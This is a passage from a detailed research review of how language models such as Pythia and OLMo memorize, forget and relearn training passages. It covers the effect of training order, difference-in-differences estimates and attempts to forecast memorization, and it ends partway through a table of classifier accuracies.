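Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of memorization happens very early in training, but the last column of the table makes this hard to accept for recollected passages. By step 1,000, the model had trained on about 1% of the deduplicated Pile. Even if each of the 32 recollected passages had five copies in the full dataset, the model would probably have seen only one or two of the passages. It could not have learned the others from exact copies, yet its loss on the group was already lower than on the controls. These passages must have been easier to predict from the start.

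The same problem probably affects the figure for step 10,000. At that step, the model ranked the correct next token first for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, about twice the rate for the controls. Half of the memorized passages were recited and half were recollected, so even if the model got every token right in the recited ones, it must have got more than 60% right in the recollected ones. Most of the recollected passages had probably not appeared in training by then, and Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that one appearance would not have been enough to learn them. More likely, the model had seen near-copies of these passages, which were mostly legal and biblical. Knowing their common phrases may well count as memorization, but the model would have memorized those phrases from other documents.

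Early memorization is more plausible for recited passages. Huang and colleagues found that memorized text typically occurred about nine times per million training sequences. At that rate, a passage would have appeared two or three times by step 256, about nine times by step 1,000 and more than 90 times by step 10,000. The separation at step 256 could still reflect formulaic wording, but by step 10,000 many of these passages had appeared often enough for the model to learn them.

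The controls do not show whether the model's early success on the memorized passages came from memorization or general ability, because the group matched them to those passages by number of copies and not by subject or predictability. The controls also came from the end of the training data, so the model trained on them late, whereas memorized passages could have appeared at any time. This difference may have widened the gap later in training, but it can't explain a gap at step 1,000, when the model had trained on almost none of the rare passages in either group. A better comparison would use new passages of the same kind, such as court opinions written after the Pile's cutoff. If a checkpoint predicted those just as well, its early success on the memorized passages would come from general ability.

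Choosing passages by the final result creates another bias. The sample leaves out any passage that an earlier checkpoint could reproduce but the final model could not, so it cannot be used to measure how much the model had memorized at any given step. The extraction rates are also imprecise because there are only 64 memorized passages per model, which gives a rate of 50% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

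### Does memorization develop at the same time as grammar?

Eichin and colleagues compared these curves with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. Each question is a pair of slightly different sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and the model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Accuracy first plateaued after roughly 5,000 or 10,000 steps (the paper gives both figures). By then the model could already predict most tokens in the memorized passages, so the group concludes that memorization happens during generalization, or even before it.

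Their own results give a reason for doubt, because the loss flattened at around step 5,000 for the controls as well as for the memorized passages. The model never learned to recite the controls, so their early fall in loss probably reflects general learning, and the similar fall for memorized passages may have much the same cause. In that case, BLiMP accuracy and token accuracy rose together because both depend on how well the model predicts English. By the strict definition of memorization, full extraction, basic grammar came before most of the recitation. Almost half of the memorized passages were extractable only by the middle of training, long after the grammar scores had leveled off.

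BLiMP is also a narrow test of general ability. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied harder tasks using ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training sample as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They then briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, coding, common-sense questions and specialist questions. Scores improved steadily only after the model had memorized many samples, and mathematics and coding required many more than the other subjects. They describe this as a local form of grokking, in which different kinds of data go through the transition at different times.

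Li and colleagues define memorization much more loosely than verbatim recall. OLMoE trained on most of its data about once, and they acknowledge that its loss on a sample could become low before it had trained on that sample. They therefore measured something closer to fluency in predicting a kind of text. In their most striking graphs, test accuracy jumps well after the training loss has settled, partly because they grouped the questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly. Each group was bound to improve sharply at about that step. The differences between subjects are better evidence, and they suggest that a model can predict text about mathematics long before it can solve mathematical problems.

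Whether general ability comes first thus depends on the ability. Models learn token frequencies and basic grammar before they can recite most memorized passages in full, but some problem-solving skills may develop later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues suggest that memorization may even require language ability. They cite a finding that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Earlier in training, a model may lack the internal representations it needs to encode a long passage. In Pythia, 10–20% of training would be roughly steps 14,000 to 29,000, after the first plateau on BLiMP. But they also cite evidence that later checkpoints memorize more readily, so it is unclear whether there is a peak.

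### Do the two studies disagree about model size?

Eichin and colleagues say their results contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorize faster. They make this claim only in passing, based on the loss and extraction curves for Pythia models of different sizes. The two studies measured different things. Tirumala and colleagues tested models of every size on the same text, whereas Eichin and colleagues drew a separate sample for each model from the sequences it had memorized by the end of training.

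Using a separate sample of passages for each model size can hide an effect of size. A large model might learn every passage sooner than a small one does, but also memorize some difficult passages that the small one never learns. Those passages would raise the large model's average time to extraction, so the two models could appear equally fast. Eichin and colleagues also found that larger models had a lower loss on the controls, which fits the earlier finding that larger models predict their training text better. Tracking the same passages across all model sizes would be a fairer test. Until someone does this, Tirumala and colleagues' result is more reliable, at least for models that make many passes over a small dataset.

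### Memorized labels in classification tasks

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, studied a different kind of memorization, in which a model learns the wrong label for an example. The title refers to the order of a network's layers, not of events in training. Several studies of image classifiers had concluded that the lower layers, which process the input first, learn general features and the deeper layers memorize exceptions.

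To test this idea on language, Dankers and Titov took four small pretrained models, including Pythia 160M, and trained them for 50 more epochs on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They changed 15% of the training labels at random. By the end, the models had learned nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. They then replaced some layers with those from a copy trained on the correct labels. Replacing one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization, and in two tasks they examined closely, undoing all of it took seven to ten of the 12 layers. Lower layers generally mattered more than deeper ones, contrary to the results for images. However, deeper layers played a larger part in tasks where the model did better on new examples, so Dankers and Titov do not reject the original idea entirely.

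These results do not show whether a language model generalizes before it memorizes passages. The models had already learned much about language before they saw any of the labels, so the experiment's design ensured that general ability came first. A wrong label also conflicts with what the model has learned from the other examples, so the model has to override its general knowledge to produce it, whereas general knowledge usually supplies many of the right words in a memorized passage. Dankers and Titov warn that verbatim memorization of long strings may affect a model differently.

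## Are memorized passages forgotten as training continues?

After a model trains on a passage, later training on other text changes weights that may have helped it recall the passage. Neural networks often lose earlier learning this way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some forgetting would be welcome here because, as Wei and colleagues point out, citing Jagielski and colleagues, it gives a form of privacy to people whose details appear in the training data. But a model that no longer recites a passage may still hold most of the information needed to recite it.

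### How quickly does recall fade?

A forgetting curve tracks how well a model predicts or recites a fixed set of text while it trains on other text. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models tend to forget less over training. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, summarize that study's curves as a logarithmic decline to a stable baseline that depends mainly on model size. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found a power-law relationship between the number of training steps and the forgetting of facts learned in pretraining.

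A simple power-law forgetting curve and one with a baseline both fall steeply at first and then flatten. The power law keeps falling toward zero, while the baseline means that the model retains something indefinitely. Over a single training run, it would be hard to tell a very slow decline from a stable level. Forgetting facts also differs from forgetting exact wording, because later training data can repeat a fact in other words.

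### How much remains of a single exposure?

Forgetting is hard to measure in an ordinary training run because the model's general ability changes at the same time. If a model predicts a passage better after training on it, it may have memorized the passage or become better at English. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in Pythia using difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They compared the model's improvement on text from a training batch with its improvement on held-out text over the same period.

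The following invented numbers show how this works. Each is an average log-probability per token, so values closer to zero are better.

| | Just before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the batch | −2.50 | −2.30 | +0.20 |
| Held-out text | −2.60 | −2.45 | +0.15 |

The model improved by 0.15 on text it never trained on, so the estimated memorization is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. Comparing the two rows only at the later checkpoint would give 0.15, which is three times too high, because the batch was easier to predict from the start. In general,

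$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that the checkpoint at step $c$ assigns to text from the batch used at step $g$, and $\infty$ marks held-out text. The estimate is unbiased if the model would have improved as much on the batch as on the held-out text without training on the batch, and if the batch had no effect before the model trained on it. The two sets of text do not have to be equally difficult.

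Lesci and colleagues followed models trained on the deduplicated Pile through their first pass over the data, which ended at about step 95,000. They sampled 100 training sequences from each 1,000-step interval, along with 2,000 held-out sequences, and measured the log-probability of each whole sequence every 1,000 steps.

Memorization just after training on a batch was stronger early in the run than late. It followed the learning rate, which falls along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. Memorization of the batch then faded, but on average it leveled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the 70M model retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass through the data, estimated memorization was no longer significantly different from zero for many batches, and the most recent batches were retained best.

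Lesci and colleagues conclude that the models had forgotten many of the batches. This conclusion may be too strong, because 100 sequences give an imprecise estimate. More of the estimates became significant when the group averaged over batches, so a small effect could remain in batches where they detected none. The estimates are also a poor measure of recitation, because Pythia 12B can recite fewer than 2% of the sequences in its training data. An average over random sequences therefore mainly reflects small changes in the probability of text that the model could never recite.

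### Does it matter when a passage appears?

The group that trained Pythia had expected later text to be memorized more, since the model would have less time to work it into its general representations. To test this, Biderman and colleagues divided the training data, in its original order, into groups of 512 sequences and counted how many in each group the 12B model could recite. If every sequence has the same small chance of being memorized, wherever it occurs, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

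$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}$$

$P(n)$ is the share of groups with $n$ memorized sequences, and $\lambda$ is the average number per group. With 1.62% of sequences memorized, $\lambda$ is about 8.3, and about 70% of groups should contain between 6 and 11 memorized sequences. The researchers compared the real counts with the predicted ones in a quantile–quantile plot, which plots the sorted values against each other and gives a straight line when the fit is good. The fit was very close with and without deduplication, and they concluded that training order has little effect. They still suggested putting sensitive text first, because developers might notice during the run that the model had memorized it.

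This test could easily miss a moderate effect, because sorting the counts discards their order. Suppose the average count had increased steadily from 7.5 at the start of training to 9.1 at the end, a rise of more than a fifth. The standard deviation of the counts would have risen only from 2.88 to 2.92, and the plot would have looked almost the same. Plotting the counts against the training step would be more sensitive.

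Wei and colleagues tested the effect of order using the randomized insertions in the training data of their Hubble models. The inserted text included book passages, biographies, court cases, chats and test questions. Before inserting it, they removed 7,540 documents that matched it, so that their count of copies would be accurate. They placed each copy whole between two documents in a training sequence, with at most one copy per sequence. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

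Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted repeated passages during only one half or one quarter of each run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models could forget inserted text once they stopped seeing it. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the final model had memorized more than a model that saw them spread over the whole run. This difference could reflect frequency as well as timing, because fitting the copies into a quarter of the run makes them four times as frequent. Comparing the first quarter with the last holds frequency constant and provides the best evidence that timing matters. The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early in training.

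A 2026 workshop study, *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, reports a similar recency bias in OLMo-2 13B. The model was significantly more likely to reproduce text from the cooldown, the final phase of training, than earlier text, even though it had seen the cooldown text fewer times. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward zero during the cooldown and often choose different kinds of text for it, so the text itself may account for part of the difference.

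### Why do the results on order differ?

| Study | Text tested | Measure | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Openings of all training sequences, including repeated text | Exact recitation of 32 tokens | Little or none |
| Lesci and colleagues | Random sequences from deduplicated data | Change in probability | Recent text retained better |
| Wei and colleagues | Inserted text, confined to part of the run | Loss, answer choice and generation | Late text memorized better |
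| OLMo-2 13B study | Cooldown text and earlier text | Probability and extraction | Cooldown text more extractable |

The choice of model cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the first two groups both tested Pythia. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the measures and statistical methods. These probably contributed, but repetition may matter more. At the median rate Huang and colleagues found, a passage that Pythia can reproduce verbatim recurs about every 110 steps. Even if the tested copy came at the start of training, the model would have trained on another copy shortly before the end. In Hubble's first-quarter experiment, by contrast, the model trained on no more copies during the last three quarters.

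If this is right, the order of the training data matters mainly for text that appears in only one part of training rather than throughout. Placing a document early would then help keep the model from reproducing it only if the later data contain no copies or long quotations. A developer who moved a well-known novel to the start of training would gain little if thousands of web pages quoting it came afterwards.

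In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) studied training over several passes through the same data. They found that recency alone did not determine what models memorized, and that models memorized different parts of a mixed dataset in distinct bursts. This is compatible with the explanation based on repetition, since every sequence appears again on each pass.

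The learning rate could also produce a recency effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training write more of each batch into the weights but also overwrite more of what the model learned before. Small updates late in training do less of both, so late text survives better. The result for OLMo-2's cooldown fits this. But late text has also had less time to fade, and in an ordinary run the learning rate falls as the end approaches, so the two explanations lead to similar predictions. Neither Lesci and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule separately. Training two models on the same data in the same order, one with a constant learning rate, would help distinguish the explanations.

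Models might also remember text seen late in training better because they are more capable by then. Chang and colleagues found evidence against this explanation, at least for facts, since pretraining on more data did not significantly improve a model's ability to acquire or keep them.

Biderman, the Pythia paper's first author, now accepts that training order affects memorization. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that better methods have confirmed the original hypothesis that models memorize later data more. It also cites evidence that memorization scores spike at the end of training and that memorization of earlier text fades unless the text is repeated.

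### Passages that are lost and relearned

Averages can hide large changes in individual passages. Leybzon and Kervadec tested OLMo-7B on the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million of its training documents, using 112 checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart. The model could recite the second half of 44,559 of these passages at one or more checkpoints. It could recite 26,423 at the final checkpoint, but only 1,127 at every checkpoint after the untrained one. Many passages alternated between being memorized and forgotten, and most of them had 15 to 20 separate periods of being memorized.

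Leybzon and Kervadec describe this as forgetting and re-memorization, but much of it could happen without either. Suppose the model has a stable 80% chance of reciting a certain passage at any checkpoint, because its top choices are nearly tied at one or two tokens. Over 111 trained checkpoints, we would expect about 18 separate spells of recitation. Leybzon and Kervadec also report that some passages came back after the model had markedly forgotten them. This is better evidence, though a single early mistake can alter the rest of a greedily decoded output and make the model seem to have changed much more than it has.

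Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend placing sensitive data in the middle of training, when the number of memorized passages grew most slowly. The counts don't support this recommendation because they don't take into account when the model trained on each passage. Half of the passages memorized at the end of training first became extractable within the first 6% of it. If each passage occurred only once in the training data, most of these would not have appeared by then, so the model must have relied on other copies, close variants or predictable wording, as with Pythia's early successes. Leybzon and Kervadec removed duplicates from their sample, but not from the training data. The counts therefore mainly describe common text and are a poor guide to where a rare, sensitive document should go.

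### Is forgotten text gone?

A passage that a model stops reproducing and later reproduces again may have stayed in its weights throughout. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for such "latent" memories in the open models Pythia 1B and Amber-7B. They took passages from early in training, gave the model 32 tokens and let it generate the next 64. They then measured the Levenshtein distance between the output and the original text, which is the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. This measure is more forgiving than exact matching, since one extra token adds only one edit.

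The group wanted complex text that the model had seen only once, so they used deduplicated data and kept only passages that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original size. In a further check, they excluded passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training sequence.

Between steps 10,000 and 43,000, Pythia's outputs for individual passages improved as often as they deteriorated, and their average distance from the original text showed no trend. The model even became able to recite some passages without any recorded new exposure to them. The spread of the distances did not grow either. It would have grown if each update did lasting random damage, and a statistical test firmly rejected that pattern. Duan and colleagues suggest that some process in training stabilizes a memorized passage.

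However, text that a model has never memorized might show the same stability. The model's output for a new passage would also vary from one checkpoint to the next, around a level set by how predictable the passage is. The vast majority of passages in the study were not memorized at either of the two checkpoints the researchers compared most closely, so the overall average mostly describes unmemorized text. Showing that memory is stable would require comparing memorized passages with new text of similar difficulty.

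*Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tests the idea more directly by adding random noise to the model's weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, similar to the size of the changes during training. The researchers made 200 altered copies of the model and kept the one whose output was closest to the true text. They report that this recovered passages the original model had failed to recite, and that a test based on the model's loss could identify such passages with high accuracy.

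Choosing the best of 200 outputs requires knowing the original text, so a developer auditing a model could use this procedure, but someone trying to steal unknown text could not use it as it stands. Picking the best of 200 would also somewhat improve the result for text the model had never seen, so only improvement beyond that amount is evidence of memory.

Another reason for caution is that the published examples are weak evidence that a model can retain a passage after a single exposure. They are a Creative Commons licence notice, an automated message directing Spanish speakers to other help channels, and a website's disclaimer. All three are stock text that probably exists in many slightly different versions, which a search for 30 matching tokens can miss. At steps 15,000 and 19,000, Pythia still reproduced the licence wording but ended it with the wrong date. It seems to have retained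 the wording that other documents would reinforce, but not the date specific to this one.

The OLMo-2 study gives some indirect support for the idea of latent memory. Some developers merge several trained copies of a model by averaging their weights. Memorized text was often more extractable from the merged models than from any of the copies, although the merged models' loss suggested less overfitting. We would expect this result if random changes late in training partly hid memorized passages, because averaging cancels random changes that differ between the copies. However, a finding about one model, taken from the paper's abstract, cannot establish that cause.

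### What weakens a memorized passage?

Eichin and colleagues tried to work out which parts of training strengthen a memorized passage and which weaken it. They used the same recited, recollected and control passages as in their study of timing. Their method divides each update to the weights into contributions from different sources, such as a single training sequence or weight decay. The change in a passage's loss due to one source is

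$$\Delta\ell(x) = -\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert \cdot \lVert u\rVert \cdot \cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on passage $x$, averaged along the straight path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$ is the passage's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss responds to changes in the weights. The vector $u$ is the source's part of the update, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is its size. The cosine is the alignment between $\Phi(x)$ and $u$. It is positive if $u$ lowers the loss on the passage, negative if $u$ raises it, and zero if $u$ leaves it unchanged.

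For example, take a passage with a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.01. With an alignment of 0.35, the update lowers the passage's loss by 0.007. With an alignment of −0.05, it raises the loss by 0.001, so seven such updates would undo the earlier gain. Updates on other data can therefore erase a memorized passage even if each one raises its loss only slightly, unless the model trains on the passage again soon.

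The main differences between the groups in Pythia 1B were in alignment:

| Passages | Alignment with their own update | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3–0.4 | Negative from step 256, increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Close to zero |
| Controls | About 0.18 | Close to zero |

A passage's alignment with its own update is well below 1, partly because the optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which changes its direction. Alignment is higher for memorized passages, so for a given sensitivity and update size, one exposure lowers their loss more.

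Eichin and colleagues also use these results to explain why recited passages need many copies. Training on other data and weight decay both weaken the model's memory of these passages, so the model has to see them again to restore what it has lost. Recollected passages need only a few copies because they depend on directions in the weights that other training hardly disturbs. This weakening effect was smaller in larger models, which fits Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less.

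This explanation calls for some caution because the loss on memorized passages was roughly flat for most of training. If a frequent passage's loss falls each time it appears but stays level overall, something else must raise it between appearances. Repetition could drive the loss on recited passages below the level that the rest of the data would support. Their negative alignment could thus be a result of repetition as well as a reason they need it.

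The sampling method could explain the result for recollected passages. If other data had pushed strongly against a passage this rare, the final model probably could not have recited it, and the passage would not have been in the sample. Near-zero alignment for the rare passages that the final model could still recite therefore does not show that rare passages in general are safe from being overwritten.

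Eichin and colleagues also measured simulated updates rather than tracing the real occurrences of each passage. At each checkpoint, they took a batch from the end of the training data, added the test passages and calculated a single update. Pythia's public checkpoints lack the optimizer's state, so they estimated how the optimizer would scale the gradients and left out momentum, its running average of past gradients. Momentum probably caused the delayed peak in recall in Huang and colleagues' insertion experiments, and a one-step calculation without momentum cannot capture that kind of effect. Each group also had only 32 passages, so the averages may not hold for memorized text as a whole.

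## Can we predict which passages a model will memorize?

An engineer who discovers after an expensive training run that a model reproduces private text may have to discard the model. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues investigated whether the engineer could find out earlier. In their scenario, an engineer is about to train a model with billions of parameters on a dataset that contains a small amount of text the model should not memorize. The engineer can run some tests, provided they use much less compute than the full run. An estimate of average memorization would not help much, because the engineer is worried about particular passages.

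The group tried to predict which passages Pythia 12B would memorize, using either smaller Pythia models at the end of their training or earlier checkpoints of the 12B model itself. They predicted that the finished 12B model would produce a passage's 32-token continuation exactly only if the smaller model or earlier checkpoint could already do so, and that it would in every such case.

### Why misses matter more than false alarms

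The group scored each predictor on two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of passages that the predictor flagged and the final model memorized. $FP$ is the number of flagged passages that the model did not memorize, and $FN$ is the number of memorized passages that the predictor missed. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the model memorized, and recall is the share of memorized passages that the predictor flagged. In this section, "recall" always means this statistic, not a model's memory of a text.

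A false alarm might lead the engineer to abandon a cheap test model that was worth continuing. A miss is much worse, because the engineer then pays for the full run and gets a model that may leak the passage. The group therefore wanted high recall and would have accepted low precision, but their predictions had high precision and low recall.

Pythia 70M, the smallest model, had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.197. Suppose the 12B model memorizes 1,000 passages. The 70M model would recite about 206 passages, including 197 of those 1,000. If the small model recites a sensitive passage, the engineer can be fairly sure that the large one will too. If it doesn't, the engineer has learned very little, because these figures imply that the 12B model memorized about 1.3% of the sequences that the 70M model could not recite, not far below its overall rate of 1.62%.

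### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints compared

The table combines the paper's results for both kinds of predictor. The compute column is calculated from the paper's approximation that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Predictor | Compute, as a share of the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
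| 160M, finished | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 12B after 65 million sequences | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
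| 12B after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million sequences | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Even the 6.9B model, which takes more than half as much compute to train as the 12B model, missed a fifth of the passages. Only the last checkpoint found more than 90%, and by then the engineer would have used 86% of the compute budget. Despite the word "predictable" in the paper's title, the group concludes that neither method is reliable unless it uses a sizable fraction of the compute for the full run. The group's conclusions were more optimistic in an earlier draft because an error in the analysis code had substantially inflated the checkpoints' recall. The group corrected those figures and revised the conclusions.

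The results were similar when the group required 64 correct tokens instead of 32, although the 70M model's recall fell to 0.140. They were also similar for the models trained on the deduplicated Pile. However, all these tests used the opening tokens of each training sequence, and forecasts may work differently for later text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which develops a test of whether one model derives from another, found the strongest signs of memorization in those opening tokens.

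The small models predicted poorly mainly because they memorized too few passages rather than the wrong ones. The 70M model could recite only 206 passages for every 1,000 that the 12B model could, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.206 even with no false positives. The 12B model also memorized nearly everything that the 70M model did. A better forecast would therefore have to distinguish among the passages that the small model cannot recite, which a yes-or-no test treats alike.

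The early checkpoints have the same limitation, for a different reason. The group compared them only on the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had not trained on any others. That checkpoint had already processed all of these sequences, but it could recite only half of the ones that the finished model could. The model probably learned most of the rest from more copies or similar text later in the data, though the early checkpoint may have missed some by only one or two tokens, where it rated a wrong token slightly more likely than the correct one.

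### How much compute does a useful forecast need?

Researchers often plan large training runs using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs to predict a property of a larger one. Scaling laws work well for loss, and these relationships are usually straight lines on logarithmic axes. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues hoped to find one for memorization, so they plotted precision and recall against compute for models of different sizes at different points in training. Neither plot showed a straight line. Precision was especially irregular, and the 12B model's checkpoints fell far from the pattern of the smaller models.

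The plots did show that the best way to use a testing budget depends on its size. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, a large model trained briefly had higher recall than a small model trained for longer. From about 1% to 10%, model size made no difference. Above 10%, the best choice was the smallest model that could use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the final run. For example, with 10% of the 12B model's compute, an engineer could train the 12B model on a tenth of the data or a 1.2-billion-parameter model on all of it, and the smaller model would be the better choice. But predictions from finished models of about that size caught only slightly more than half of the memorized passages.

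Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite this study as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models. That is true of the late checkpoints if we ignore compute. At equal compute, however, the smaller model did better, with a recall of 0.795 for the fully trained 6.9B model and 0.711 for the 12B checkpoint. The claim may come from the inflated figures in the earlier draft. The equal-compute comparison is inexact because the group tested the checkpoints on only part of the data.

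A checkpoint requires no extra training if the run continues, whereas a small test model takes extra compute whatever the result. But engineers can use the small model to predict memorization before the large run begins, when removing a passage from the data is easy. The small model may also be useful in its own right.

### What is "emergent memorization"?

Researchers call an ability of language models emergent if it appears in large models but could not have been predicted from the performance of smaller ones. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues use "emergent memorization" for the similar case in which a large model memorizes data and no one could have predicted this from the behavior of smaller models. They describe their evidence as "emergent" or "semi-emergent" and acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect.

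The table shows little sign of a sudden change in the total amount memorized. Among the finished models, recall rose fairly steadily, by about 0.3 for each tenfold increase in size. Surprisingly, though, the 12B model could recite individual passages that smaller models could not.

Some of this abruptness may come from the exact-match test. Because small gains per token compound over 32 tokens, gradual improvement in predicting a passage could look like a sudden change from failure to success. Plotting the probability each model assigns to the same passages would show how many of the "emergent" cases had been improving gradually.

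Average memorization over many passages is easier to predict than memorization of a single passage. Lesci and colleagues estimated how strongly each Pythia model memorized text from different points in training and how quickly that memory faded, then compared the estimates across models. The 12B model's pattern correlated well with those of models as small as 410M. The 70M and 160M models were less useful, possibly because their training was unstable. Each estimate is an average over a group of sequences, so it would not help an engineer who is worried about one document. All the models also saw the data in the same order and had learning rates that fell in the same way, which could make their averages rise and fall together even if they memorized different passages.

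### Should an engineer put sensitive text first?

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues advise engineers to place sensitive passages at the beginning of the training data for a test run. A partly trained model has seen only the start of the data, so its failure to recite a later passage is no evidence of whether it will memorize that passage. Placing the passage first lets engineers test for memorization early and stop the run if necessary.

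This advice assumes that a passage's position does not affect whether the model memorizes it. The group based that assumption on the original Pythia result, which later studies contradict. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* adds some evidence that position matters. In Pythia, sequences from the second pass through the data showed stronger signs of memorization than those from the first. But the model had presumably trained on the second-pass sequences during the first pass too, so repetition could explain part of the difference.

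If text seen late in training is easier to memorize, the engineer has to put the passage at the same point in the test run and the full run. If the test model sees the passage at the start and does not memorize it, but the large model sees it near the end, the test would understate the risk. It could then miss memorization in the large model, which is the error the engineer most wants to avoid. If the passage comes first in both runs, a false alarm is the more likely error, because the model may reproduce the passage at an early checkpoint but not later.

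Lesci and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text first to limit what the model retains. This may still make sense, but only if the engineer also moves the other copies and close variants.

### Do the properties of a passage help?

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues ignored the content of the passages and suggested that others look for properties of text that predict memorization. Prashanth and colleagues did this with logistic regression, a statistical method that combines several measurements into an estimated probability. For each passage, they measured:

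- the number of exact copies and of similar passages in the training data;
- how common its individual tokens are;
- how easily it can be compressed, and whether it follows a repeating or increasing pattern;
- the model's perplexity on the prefix, on the continuation and on both together.

They fitted separate regressions to candidates for recitation, reconstruction and recollection, so that the same measurement could have a different weight in each category. They compared these with a single regression for all passages. Because three regressions can fit the data more flexibly than one, they also compared the three with another set of three, fitted to groups chosen by an automated search for the best division. That search divided the passages by compressibility and then by number of copies.

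The regressions based on the taxonomy were generally the most accurate, and their estimated probabilities were closest to the true rates. The exception was recollection, where precision was low, so many of the rare passages they flagged were not memorized. This weakness matters because Prashanth and colleagues point to recollection as the category to watch for leaks of personal information.

The regression weights also suggest what makes a passage memorable, although the group warns that they can be misleading. A predictable continuation favored memorization in all three categories. A rare passage was less likely to be memorized if it contained rare tokens. An unpredictable prefix favored memorization for recitation and recollection, and the group suggests that an unusual prefix acts as a unique label for the text that follows it. However, the group writes in the paper's introduction that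 predictable prefixes enable recitation. Both statements may be true if they describe different comparisons, because a regression weight shows the effect of the prefix when the other measurements, including the predictability of the continuation, stay the same.

In a separate comparison, the models memorized a larger share of code than of ordinary language in every category and at every model size. Before training, an engineer could take into account whether a passage is code, how many copies of it there are, and how compressible it is.

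Perplexity is different because it has to be computed with a model, and the finished model's perplexity is available only after training. It is also closely related to the outcome. Any token that the model does not rank first has a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. If the total loss over 32 tokens is below 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity below about 1.02, every token must rank first and the model must recite the passage. A regression that uses perplexity therefore partly describes what the model has already memorized and does not show how well the engineer could have predicted it.

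### Can an early checkpoint's loss give more warning?

An early checkpoint's loss on a passage can be used to predict whether the model will memorize it. Unlike a test of exact recitation, loss usually distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. It also has an adjustable threshold, which a yes-or-no test lacks, so an engineer who wants to miss fewer passages can flag more of them and accept more false alarms.

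Partial matches can also help predict memorization. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It reports that overlap in short runs of tokens between a model's output and a training example was an early sign that the model would memorize the example verbatim. The pattern was less consistent for Pythia 1.4B than for larger models. The result may not apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning usually involves several passes over the same examples.

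Eichin and colleagues tested whether loss could predict memorization early in pretraining. They used the 128 passages from their study of timing, half of which the final model had memorized, and trained a linear classifier to identify the memorized ones. At each checkpoint, they gave it the loss on a passage, five features from their analysis of weight updates (such as sensitivity and alignment), or both. They trained the classifier on five sixths of the passages, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested every passage.

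| Model and checkpoint | Loss only | Loss and update features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

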